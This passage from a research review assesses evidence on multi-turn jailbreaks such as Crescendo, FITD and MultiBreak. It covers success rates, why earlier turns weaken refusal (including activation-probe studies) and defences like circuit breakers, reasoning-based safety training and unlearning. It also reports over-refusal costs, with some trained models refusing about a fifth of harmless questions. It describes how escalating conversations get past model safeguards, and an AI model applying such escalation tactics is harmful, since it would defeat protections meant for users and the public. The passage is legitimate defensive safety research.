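The jump cannot be attributed entirely to the reframing phase, which presents the request as a legitimate task. When the target began to disclose material during reframing, the program could switch straight to the scoring rules for extraction, even though the researchers had nominally stopped it before that phase. In the full version, reframing directly produced only about 10 per cent of the successes, while extraction produced 73 per cent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effects of the two phases.

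A more basic limitation of the design as a test of gradual escalation is that it removes the later phases but never the earlier ones. An attack that stops after probing the target's limits has barely asked for the restricted content, so its low success rate is unsurprising. Testing whether the build-up is necessary would require skipping it and starting with reframing. Each cut-off was also run only once. Three runs of the full program had strict success rates between 66.7 and 78.6 per cent, so the 7-point difference between stopping after reframing and continuing to extraction could be due to chance.

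### More turns and more attempts in MultiBreak

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations of different lengths on a much larger scale, using 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. Their advantage over single-turn attacks on the same subjects grew with the number of turns. In one subject category, the success rate was 44.8 percentage points higher for six-turn conversations than for single-turn attacks.

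These figures overstate the benefit of extra turns because of how the researchers selected the conversations. Their program wrote candidates, tried them on several models, and generally kept those that succeeded in at least three quarters of trials. The single-turn attacks came from another program, apparently without the same selection. The 44.8-point figure also covers only the five categories with the lowest single-turn scores. Some categories score low partly by chance, so they would tend to score higher in any second test.

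A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the first problem. The researchers used their program to turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations, without discarding the ones that failed.

| Target model | Original single message | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

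Conversations still did better than single messages, but by only 3 to 13 points, and going beyond six turns reduced success on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a rate of 8 per cent is only four successes in 50. The program had also trained mainly on conversations of two to six turns, and its longer conversations kept less closely to the original request. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence for a modest benefit from several turns and no good evidence that more turns are always better. Because the messages were scripted, it did not test a Crescendo attack that builds on the replies.

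MultiBreak is more informative about the number of attempts. Song and colleagues sent the same conversations to each target one, five and ten times, and did the same with older collections such as RedQueen, which is built from templates. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 80.4 per cent of MultiBreak's conversations succeeded on one attempt, compared with 58.2 per cent of RedQueen's. After ten attempts, the figures were 93.2 and 93.0 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 22.2 points to 0.2.

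With a different judge, Llama Guard, RedQueen's success rate was only 6.2 per cent after one attempt and 21.8 per cent after ten, compared with 88.4 per cent for MultiBreak. Whether extra attempts can make up for a weaker attack therefore depends heavily on the judge's criteria for success.

### Would fresh single messages work as well?

An escalating attack often gets up to ten chances to succeed in one run. Sceptics can therefore argue that researchers should compare a ten-turn attack with ten single-turn attempts, each making a well-disguised request in a new chat. If those attempts succeed as often, the conversation adds nothing except more chances.

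Li and colleagues apparently repeated their requests within one chat, so those results do not resolve this objection. Their results for direct requests can still be used to make a rough estimate of how often repeated attempts in new chats could succeed. The upper limits below use the formula for the chance of at least one success and assume that every task is equally difficult. The lower limits assume that the model always accepts some tasks and always refuses the rest, so repeating a request does not help.

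| Target model | One direct request | Possible range for ten fresh requests | FITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 34% to 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 43% to 99.6% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 12% to 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 5% to 40% | 44% |

On three of the four models, the upper limit is at least as high as FITD's success rate. On Llama-3.3-70B, it is only 4 points lower, and it is based on only five successful direct requests. The experiment therefore cannot rule out the objection, even with plain requests. Disguising the requests well would raise the chance of success on each attempt, which would also raise the upper limit. However, the true figures are probably well below these limits, because models refuse some tasks almost every time.

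There is also some direct evidence that one message can be enough. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker to get past another AI agent's guardrails. The best success rate during training was 73.1 per cent with a single message and 77.4 per cent with up to three turns. The single-turn attacker's messages could have been much longer but ended up at about 70 tokens (words or parts of words), so it did not need to fit a long conversation into one message. However, three turns leave little room for gradual escalation, and the result may not apply to longer conversations with a chatbot.

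*M2S* took conversations from a collection of human multi-turn jailbreaks and rewrote each as a single structured message. The rewritten attacks succeeded 70.6 to 95.9 per cent of the time, depending on the target, and in the best case beat the original conversations by 17.5 percentage points. Evidently, these attacks do not always have to be spread over several turns to work. But human testers had already worked out what to say over the course of a conversation, so the result does not show that an attacker could have written an equally good single message from scratch.

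In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to choose among 40 persuasion techniques during a conversation. It succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time on average across four target models, and the median success reportedly came on turn 1. If so, at least half of the successes needed no escalation, like the first-round successes in ADVERSA. However, the training gave extra reward for early success, which favoured strong opening messages. Results from such an attacker can show that many tasks do not need a long conversation, but they are a poor measure of how much a patient approach would add on tasks where the opening fails.

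The best evidence that gradual escalation does more than add attempts comes from models that hardly ever accept a direct request. In the original Crescendo experiments, LLaMA-2 70b refused every repeated direct request but carried out most of the tasks under Crescendo, although Crescendo sent more messages. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, the rising, constant and shuffled conversations all had the same number of turns, so the rising order's lead of at least 34 points cannot come from having more turns.

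*SEMA* (2026) judges only the last reply in a conversation, so a longer conversation does not provide extra chances to succeed within a run, which is one of the advantages that sceptics point to. The paper reports that its trained multi-turn attacker still had the highest success rate on a single attempt, and that it turned additional attempts into successes more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. This is evidence that using several turns can make each attempt more likely to succeed. However, the attacker plans all of its messages in advance and ignores the target's replies, so the result is stronger evidence for multi-turn attacks in general than for Crescendo's method of building on the target's latest reply.

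## Why the model's earlier replies weaken refusal

Li and colleagues found that on Llama-3 the order of the messages matters as well as their number, but this doesn't explain why the earlier turns make refusal less likely. To investigate that, some researchers change one part of a conversation and measure the model's next words. Others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

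### Four explanations

By the time the pupil in the tutoring example asks for linking sentences and a title, the conversation already contains most of an essay in the assistant's words. There are at least four possible reasons why the assistant agrees.

One explanation is pattern continuation. After four paragraphs of an essay, a model is more likely to continue the essay than to refuse. Russinovich and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text the model generated itself. If pattern continuation were the full explanation, related text should weaken refusal no matter who wrote it.

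Another explanation is consistency. Post-training teaches assistants to stay coherent across a conversation, and a late refusal would contradict the help already given. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view. If this explanation is right, the same text should weaken refusal more when it is labeled as the assistant's.

The model may also comply because the last message is worded harmlessly and never mentions an essay. If refusal depends mainly on the latest message, naming the forbidden thing in that message should make the model refuse again, even after an identical conversation.

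Finally, a gap in safety training may weaken refusal. *Response Attack* (2025) argues that this training mainly targets harmful requests and often overlooks unsafe content earlier in the conversation. If so, a detector trained on single requests would probably miss harm that builds up over several turns.

These explanations are compatible, so the useful question is how much each one contributes. A training gap could be the reason the other three apply, since a model with enough training on refusing late in a conversation might not continue the pattern.

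### Three messages about a swear word

Russinovich and colleagues ran their tests on LLaMA-2 70b because its weights are public, which let them read the probability of each possible next token. They first gave the model a friendly sentence followed by the word "You" and measured how likely it was to continue with a particular insult. Then they made the preceding text angrier in stages, and the probability rose each time. This is pattern continuation in its simplest form, but the prompts contained no request that the model could refuse, so the test is only weak evidence about refusal.

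The second test used a short Crescendo conversation. In message A, the user asks for a history of English profanity, in message B for a history of one swear word, and in message C for a paragraph using "it". In a variant, C′, the user makes the same request but names the word.

LLaMA-2 tends to begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and a helpful answer with "Sure". The researchers therefore used the probability of "Sure" to estimate how likely the model was to comply.

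| Messages sent | Final request | Estimated chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| B | History of the word | 36.2% |
| A, B | History of the word | 99.99% |
| B, C | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| A, B, C′ | Paragraph using the named word | Under 1% |

The last two rows have the same history and ask for the same thing, so the difference must come from naming the word. Pattern continuation or consistency alone can't easily explain this, because the model had just written about the word, and using it in a paragraph would have continued the pattern equally well under either wording. On this task, the attack needed the history as well as a vague, harmlessly worded last message, because message C mostly failed when the conversation began with B.

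The first message made a large difference. If the conversation starts with B, the chance that the model answers both B and C is 0.362 × 0.173, or about 6 per cent. If the model has already answered A, that chance is almost 100 per cent. The reason is less clear, because the paper does not specify whether the reply to B was the same text in both conversations. Without A, the model may have written a shorter or more guarded history, so the lower chance of answering C could come from the missing first exchange or from a different reply to B.

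Judging compliance from one token is also risky. A helpful answer can begin with "I". When *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) altered a small Qwen model's activations to trigger refusals, some changes made "I'm" likely, but the model continued with "I'm happy" instead of "I'm sorry". Conversely, a reply that starts with "Sure" may still avoid the swear word. A reply that opens with "Here" counts as neither a success nor a failure.

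Such errors could easily distort the difference between 36.2 and 17.3 per cent. But they are a poor explanation for the drop from 99.9 per cent to under 1, because LLaMA-2 would have to start its helpful replies differently just when the user names the word.

The researchers read the percentages from the model's probabilities for one exact wording rather than measuring them over repeated trials, and another wording could have given quite different numbers. The test covers one mild task on one model from 2023. It shows that a small change of wording can decide the outcome, but not how often it does.

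### One sentence at a time

To find out which part of the model's own text mattered, Russinovich and colleagues cut the reply to message B down to its first sentence, followed it with message C, and measured the probabilities of "Sure" and "I". Then they restored the reply one sentence at a time and measured again each time.

Compliance became more likely as the reply grew. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when the researchers removed it and reran the test, the probability of "Sure" still rose to 100 per cent. They kept removing the most influential sentence and saw similar results each time, so no single sentence was responsible.

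The rise stopped when a sentence contained a reminder that the task was sensitive, such as a remark that the word is controversial. The model had written that sentence too, so its own text can support a later refusal as well as weaken it. Both pattern continuation and consistency predict this, because one warning makes another more likely and commits the model to a cautious position. This effect may help explain why deleting refusals helps Crescendomation on some tasks, since a refusal is a much stronger warning than a passing remark.

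The test does not control for length. Each restored sentence made the conversation longer as well as more relevant, and the test did not include unrelated sentences for comparison. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because a cautionary sentence also adds length but has the opposite effect.

### Reading the model's activations

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines the internals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and of a version hardened with circuit breakers, extra training meant to disrupt harmful replies as the model writes them. Crescendo often succeeds against the hardened version too. Blake Bullwinkel of Microsoft is the lead author, and Russinovich and Salem are co-authors, so the paper is not an independent check on the original work.

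The researchers first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. They collected 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each a single prompt with its reply, and recorded the activations for every reply token. The probe learned to classify which set a token came from. On tokens not used in training, its accuracy was 99.7 per cent for the original model and 99.9 per cent for the hardened one. These figures may be too high, because the researchers appear to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

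They then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand and kept the final reply from each. They fed each reply back to the model word for word, first with only the last user message before it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the full conversation. The reply itself never changed, so any difference in the probe's reading had to come from the text before it.

As the researchers added earlier turns, the probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the sharpest fall came from adding just one earlier exchange. The probe classified most of the reply as harmless after the gradual conversation, but it classified considerably more of the same text as harmful when the researchers replaced that conversation with a direct request for the same content.

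The team suggests that harmless wording and a gap in training may together explain why refusal weakens. In this account, no single message has an explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in the range typical of harmless answers. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the restricted content, but the model's activations have never moved into the range that triggers a refusal.

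### Does it matter who wrote the replies?

The researchers also tested the consistency explanation by putting the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message and removing the labels on the assistant's turns. If the model complies to stay consistent with its earlier replies, this should weaken the effect, because those replies now appear to be the user's words.

The probe's readings hardly changed, and four of the five recast conversations still produced the restricted content. At least in these models, the labels made almost no difference, which is evidence against consistency as the main cause. The result also fits the finding in *M2S* that a multi-turn attack can work when rewritten as a single message. The researchers note that recasting is not a practical attack by itself, because someone has to supply the model's side of the conversation.

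The labels may matter more elsewhere. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave four open models of up to 120 billion parameters the same text either as alternating turns or as one user message. The alternating turns succeeded on 97.5 per cent of tasks on average and the single message on 73.5 per cent. However, their program had searched for attacks that worked as dialogues, so any other format was likely to do worse. The program had also written the assistant's turns, so if consistency explains the difference, the models were staying consistent with text they had not generated.

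Next, the Microsoft team masked the earlier replies, which kept the model from using them when it processed the final one, but left the user's messages visible. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had been helping to make it look harmless. In others, masking had a much smaller effect, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for making the final reply look harmless. They present these results only in charts and give no average across the five conversations.

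The masking result means that the model's replies are not always the main reason for the change, but it doesn't establish how much they matter in an ordinary attack. Masking creates a conversation that no real user would have, because a message such as "expand on the second one" makes little sense when the list it refers to is hidden. The probe was also applied to a reply that already existed, so a change in its reading doesn't prove that the model would have refused to write that reply.

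### Does the model miss the harm?

These results are weak evidence that an escalating conversation causes the model to represent harmful text as harmless. They come from five conversations with two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. All five attacks succeeded, so there were no failed ones for comparison. If the probe also classified failed attacks as harmless, its readings could not explain why the others worked.

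The larger problem is that the probe was trained only on single exchanges. A reply in a long conversation differs from those examples in subject, style and position as well as in harmfulness. The probe might therefore label a reply "harmless" because the model did not represent any harm, or only because the text did not resemble the harmful training examples. The researchers acknowledge this and make the more cautious claim that their results reveal a gap between defences built on single requests and attacks that take several turns.

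Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a different conclusion with a broader test. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Using 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless goals on matching subjects, they subtracted the average activations of the harmless conversations from those of the harmful ones. The result is a direction along which harmful conversations should score higher. They tested it on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

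The two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart as the attack went on, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The opposite should have happened if the models had stopped detecting the harm. The separation was best when the model had the full history, and it generally got worse when the researchers removed the history or compressed it into a single message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model.

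The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Microsoft team applied a probe trained on single exchanges to the activations of the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez read activations at the end of the user's message, and got their best results with a direction derived from multi-turn conversations. Information about harm could be present late in an attack, but in a form that a single-turn probe does not detect. That would favour the training-gap explanation.

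*HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most of all in the late ones. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present, which could explain how a model registers harm and still complies. Husieva and Alvarez also found the two signals only weakly aligned, although they used a substitute for the refusal direction, based on the difference between successful and failed attacks.

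None of this proves that the models used the information about harm. Husieva and Alvarez describe their analysis as correlational and point out that attack messages may become more explicit towards the end, which would make them easier to separate even if the model's representation of harm stayed the same. Their direction also comes from comparing attacks with ordinary conversations, so it could partly detect that an attack is under way. A stronger test would be to change the activations during a conversation and check whether the model begins to refuse.

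### Larger and more recent models

Both studies of activations in multi-turn attacks used small open models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, but they can test whether the conversation changes the response.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, sent seven models the last message of an escalating script, once on its own and once after the four earlier turns. They used 1,000 scripts about illegal activities and 500 about offensive views. The table gives the share of scripts that succeeded against six of the models.

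| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, full history | Offensive views, last message alone | Offensive views, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
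| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the conversation history raised the success rate by 12 to 33 percentage points against all four OpenAI models in the table, including GPT-5, a reasoning model. These increases are well beyond the margin of error for 1,000 scripts. The last message in these scripts names the forbidden activity and gives a professional reason for asking. The history therefore helped even without the vague wording that decided the outcome on LLaMA-2, so harmless wording is not necessary for every model.

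When the subject was offensive views, however, the history lowered the success rate on two models, by 8 points on GPT-4o and 11 on GPT-5 Mini. Perhaps those models had criticised the views in their earlier replies, and the criticism worked like the cautionary sentence in the swear-word test. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not examine this. Their experiment also adds the user's messages and the model's replies together, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

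Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful attack's history is needed to repeat it. They deleted the earliest messages, sent the remaining ones in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. The attacks came from two programs, X-Teaming and TROJail, and had at most five turns each. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the shortest sequence that was as successful as the original averaged 51 per cent of its length, or between two and three messages.

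More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their last message, so the earlier conversation can't explain why the target complied in those cases. In the longer attacks, recent turns seem to matter most, which is consistent with the model continuing recent text, but not with a chain of commitments going back to the first message.

However, the estimates are probably somewhat low. A target can give different replies to the same messages, and the method takes the shortest sequence that works, so one lucky success can make the estimate too low. An average also hides cases like the LLaMA-2 conversation, where removing the first message made the attack fail. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker may have needed the earlier turns to discover the later messages.

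### The human foot-in-the-door effect

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door effect in people. The classic evidence for the effect is a 1966 study by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. According to *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were then much more willing to accept a far larger and uglier one. That paper introduced the FITD attack, named after the effect, on the hypothesis that a model that answers a slightly harmful prompt will be more likely to answer a worse one.

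A famous first experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of such an effect. Door-in-the-face, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, starts with a large request that the person refuses and then retreats to a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that the original 1975 study raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 per cent, a fivefold increase in the odds. A later meta-analysis found an average odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise agreement from 16.7 to only about 23 per cent. The foot-in-the-door effect may not have shrunk by the same amount, but the example is a reason not to base predictions about models on one study of road signs.

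There is some direct evidence that commitment affects models. Jordan reports that Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations and found that commitment was the strongest. With GPT-5 Mini, a scripted earlier act of compliance raised the non-refusal rate from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent.

A harmless first question does not produce this effect by itself. Jordan asked nine commercial models for a critical opinion about a class of real institutions, either directly or after a factual question on the same subject. Asking the factual question first made every model 4 to 35 percentage points less likely to give the opinion. This was not a true foot-in-the-door test, because a neutral fact is not a smaller version of a harsh judgement. A simple explanation is pattern continuation, as a model that has just given a neutral answer may continue in the same tone.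 The requests all followed one template and were much milder than those in most jailbreak studies, so the result may not apply to harmful instructions.

Jordan's main experiment is a better test of consistency because each model first refused a more extreme version of the request and then received the milder one.

| Model | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after refusing the larger request |
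|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

A refusal in the history makes some models more cautious and others less cautious, so the benefit of backtracking in an attack such as Crescendo may depend on the target. But on refused requests from public benchmarks, which were mostly for instructions, code or other usable material, no model became significantly more compliant after refusing the larger request.

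Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with the policy in its previous reply. If it refused to present a ranking as objective fact, it can still give a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to provide instructions also covers a request for shorter ones. Jordan infers this from behaviour alone and calls it only one plausible explanation.

The comparison with people fails in several ways. A person remembers refusing, but backtracking removes the refusal from the model's context. Psychologists often explain foot-in-the-door by how people see themselves after agreeing to something. That explanation requires that the person was the one who agreed, but Llama-3's activations hardly changed when the researchers presented its replies as the user's words.

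An escalating conversation also differs from the road-sign study in that the earlier replies often supply material for the final answer. In the study, only the person's willingness carried over from the small request to the large one.

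## Tests with defences in place

Most of the success rates given so far come from models protected mainly by their own safety training. Developers can also add defences to the prompt, to the model itself, or in separate software that monitors the conversation, and researchers have tested Crescendo against examples of each. Any defence can bring the success rate to zero by refusing everything, so the rate means little without knowing how many harmless requests the defence also blocks, which several of these studies did not measure.

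### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest defences change the model's input without changing the model. Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization are templates that add text before and after every user message. Self-Reminder ends with a question about whether the model's response considered accuracy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Goal Prioritization specifies which of the model's aims comes first and includes an instruction for the model to write out its thoughts each time.

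Russinovich and colleagues tested both templates on GPT-4, using their own 15 tasks and Crescendomation's usual settings. Both lowered the success rate per run on some of the harder tasks, such as the toxin recipe and the explicit scene, but made little difference on the election and climate misinformation tasks or the story with the knife fight. The researchers charted the rates for each task but gave no overall average.

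The reminders failed on tasks that GPT-4 had hardly resisted. A reminder to behave responsibly can only help if the model already treats the task as irresponsible, and it may not treat a fight scene that way. A template puts a cautionary sentence beside every message, so the drop on harder tasks fits the earlier swear-word test, where one such sentence in the conversation stopped compliance from rising.

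The attack also did better against the defences when the researchers raised the limits on rounds and backtracks from ten to twenty. With the higher limits, it succeeded at least once on the drug recipe against Self-Reminder.

Self-Reminder adds a few sentences to each message. Goal Prioritization adds much more text because the model's written thoughts accumulate in the conversation history. Russinovich and colleagues did not report how often either template made GPT-4 refuse harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the lower attack success rates came with more unnecessary refusals.

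### Circuit breakers

The extra training known as circuit breakers acts on a model's activations. The developer takes a set of harmful examples and compares the activations they produce in the original model with those in the model under training. The training then minimises this quantity:

loss on harmful examples = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the old ones. A second loss, on harmless examples, keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was. If the model starts to write harmful text, its activations should no longer support a coherent reply. When Microsoft's researchers sent a hardened Llama model five harmful requests directly, it refused four and answered the fifth with gibberish.

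The method looked very strong against single-turn attacks. Its inventors reported that various attacks not covered in training succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time on average.

Human testers soon did much better than those attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study from Scale AI, which carries out red teaming for AI developers, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people hold multi-turn conversations with defended models. On 240 HarmBench tasks, the testers succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. Automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates in the single digits against the same defences, which included circuit breakers.

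The study changed two things at once by using human attackers and giving them several turns, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from the longer conversation. The testers also used a range of tactics collected over dozens of commercial projects, so the 70 per cent is not a success rate for gradual escalation. Scale AI's Li and colleagues published 537 of the jailbreaks, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each.

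A year later, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reported tests in which the Microsoft team used PyRIT to run automated Crescendo attacks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without circuit breakers. The team planned 20 attacks for each of ten objectives and allowed ten turns and ten backtracks per attack.

| Objective | Success per run, original model | Success per run, with circuit breakers |
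|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapon manual | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Drug recipe | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Converting a firearm | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| All ten objectives | 64.2% | 54.2% |

The 54.2 per cent and 3.8 per cent figures come from different studies with different attacks, tasks and judges, and a Crescendo run has several chances to succeed. The fourteenfold difference between them therefore does not measure how much more effective Crescendo is than a single-turn attack.

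The fairer comparison is with the same model before hardening. Against that baseline, the attack success rate fell by only ten percentage points, and the fall may be due to chance. With 20 attacks per objective, every rate should be a multiple of 5 per cent. Most are not, so the team seems to have left some attacks out of the count. The published percentages fit about 173 attacks on the original model and 153 on the hardened one. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 11 points, slightly more than the difference.

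Each objective had fewer than 20 attacks, so the apparent rise on the firearm task is probably noise. The drop on the incendiary weapon task is less likely to be noise, but one large drop among ten objectives is weak evidence that the method works on a particular kind of request.

The 54.2 per cent is also only the share that a judge model scored as successful, and its verdicts did not always match the written criteria, which the researchers drew up without drawing on official policy or expert advice. Errors in scoring affect both rates more than the difference between them, unless the judge scored the hardened model's garbled replies differently. The researchers attribute the weak protection to training circuit breakers on single exchanges. They did not measure how often the hardened model disrupted harmless replies.

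### Reasoning models that check for harm

A reasoning model could use its intermediate steps to decide whether to answer a request, but *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* argues that most don't, because they learn from mathematics and coding problems, where the right approach is always to understand the problem and then solve it. In tests, seven of these models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet they went on to comply. One model, prompted to consider harm first, called a request for a sexist email unethical and then wrote the email.

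The proposed remedy, R1-ALT, uses 1,000 training examples to teach a model to add a step between restating a problem and solving it, in which it judges whether the request is harmful and stops if it is. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes about an hour on a single graphics card.

In April 2026, the researchers compared R1-ALT with small versions of DeepSeek's R1 that had no added safety training, and with two other kinds of safety training. SafeChain uses R1's own reasoning, filtered by a safety model, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 carefully selected safety examples. The researchers ran Crescendomation once on each of ten tasks at four model sizes, for a total of 40 conversations per kind of training. The last column shows the average over the same four sizes in a separate test of 250 harmless questions, many of which contain alarming words such as "kill".

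| Training | Success per run, 7B and 8B | Success per run, 14B and 32B | Success per run, all sizes | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R1) | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| SafeChain | 20% | 45% | 32.5% | Under 1% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| R1-ALT | 15% | 15% | 15% | 19.4% |

R1-ALT's 37.5-point improvement over no training is about twice the margin of error. Its lead over STAR-1 is only three conversations out of 40, which could easily be chance. STAR-1 did better on the two smaller models, where no attack succeeded in 20 conversations. Its protection largely disappeared on the larger models, where attacks succeeded in nine of 20 conversations, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

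The starting rate of 52.5 per cent may also partly reflect the models' general willingness to comply. On a separate collection of plain harmful requests, the four models without safety training complied 71 to 78 per cent of the time, so much of what safety training prevented here may have been ordinary compliance rather than the effect of the jailbreak. Two of the ten tasks, a drug recipe and a sex scene, never succeeded against any model, with or without safety training.

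STAR-1 and R1-ALT had low attack success rates, but they also refused nearly a fifth of the harmless questions. Those questions are designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but SafeChain and the untrained models hardly ever refused them. The balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions depends heavily on how many harmless examples are in the training data. With none, the 7B version of R1-ALT refused 84.4 per cent of the harmless questions. With 500 instead of the usual 100, it refused only 2 per cent but complied with 73.4 per cent of harmful requests in single-turn tests.

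The same model did much better when the whole training set was enlarged to 3,000 examples, refusing 2.4 per cent of the harmless questions and complying with 10.4 per cent of the harmful requests. That version may be the most promising, but the only reported results for it are from single-turn tests. The usual version of R1-ALT also kept its average score in mathematics and coding within about three points of the untrained model's at all four sizes.

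None of these refusal figures covers long conversations, where mistaken refusals could matter most. The researchers say that R1-ALT resists Crescendo by refusing when a conversation starts to move towards harmful content. In their example, it refuses a question about how people rationalise harmful behaviour, which a psychology student might have good reason to ask. Refusing at that point defeats the attack, but to find out how often it also blocks legitimate users, someone would have to run harmless conversations on the same subjects and count how many the model cuts short.

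### Removing the knowledge

If unlearning really removes dangerous knowledge from a model, no conversation, however long, should recover it. Scale AI's human testers cast doubt on whether it does in 2024, when they recovered biosecurity knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods in August 2026 on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. One method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when the input concerns a restricted subject, while another, ELM, trains the model to answer as a novice would. The researchers used the five-turn Crescendo script described earlier, which ends in a multiple-choice question, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

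The script was tested on both models in biology and cybersecurity, giving 20 combinations of model, method and subject. It raised the model's accuracy in only two. The table gives the biology results for Zephyr-7B, including the larger of the two rises. The white-box attack is a string of text that can only be computed with access to the model's weights.

| Unlearning method | Correct, no attack | Correct, Crescendo script | Correct, white-box attack | Correct on related harmless questions |
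|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | – | – | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 26.1% | 36.4% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 51.7% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% | 36% |

Unlearning usually left much of the knowledge in the model, though it looks like the best defence in this section if judged only by the Crescendo script. Under that script, every biology score was within five points of guessing, except for ELM and SimNPO on Zephyr. But the white-box attack restored a good deal of accuracy in most cases, so the script had failed to reach knowledge that was still there.

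The script may have failed because many of the unlearned models stopped functioning on biology once the prompt grew longer, which would make them as useless to a biology student as to an attacker. In 17 of the 20 combinations, accuracy was lower after the script than before it. Diamant and colleagues also put worked examples, harmless questions with their answers, in front of other harmless biology questions. Eight of the ten unlearned models then scored exactly 25 per cent, which is what a model would score if it gave the same letter every time, while the original models scored 99 and 100.

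The exception, Zephyr with ELM, supports this reading. It recovered about 70 per cent of its lost accuracy under the Crescendo script, but its accuracy was slightly higher, at 55.8 per cent, when the researchers gave it ordinary biology questions and answers as examples. With this model, almost any related context seems to restore the knowledge, and escalation adds nothing.

The damage to safe knowledge is severe even without a long prompt. Before unlearning, both models answered at least 98 per cent of the related harmless biology questions correctly. Afterwards, their scores ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. General tests can miss this damage. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on a broad test of knowledge but by 51 points on the related biology questions. A language model wrote those 100 questions and no human expert checked them, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but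 a few bad questions could not explain a fall of 51 points.

The script is probably also a weaker attack than Crescendomation, because it can swap in another prepared message depending on whether the model complies or refuses, but cannot write a follow-up to what the model has said. The human testers of 2024 could write such follow-ups, and they succeeded. The two studies leave open how well unlearned models would withstand an automated attacker that writes its own follow-ups.

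### Filters on the finished text

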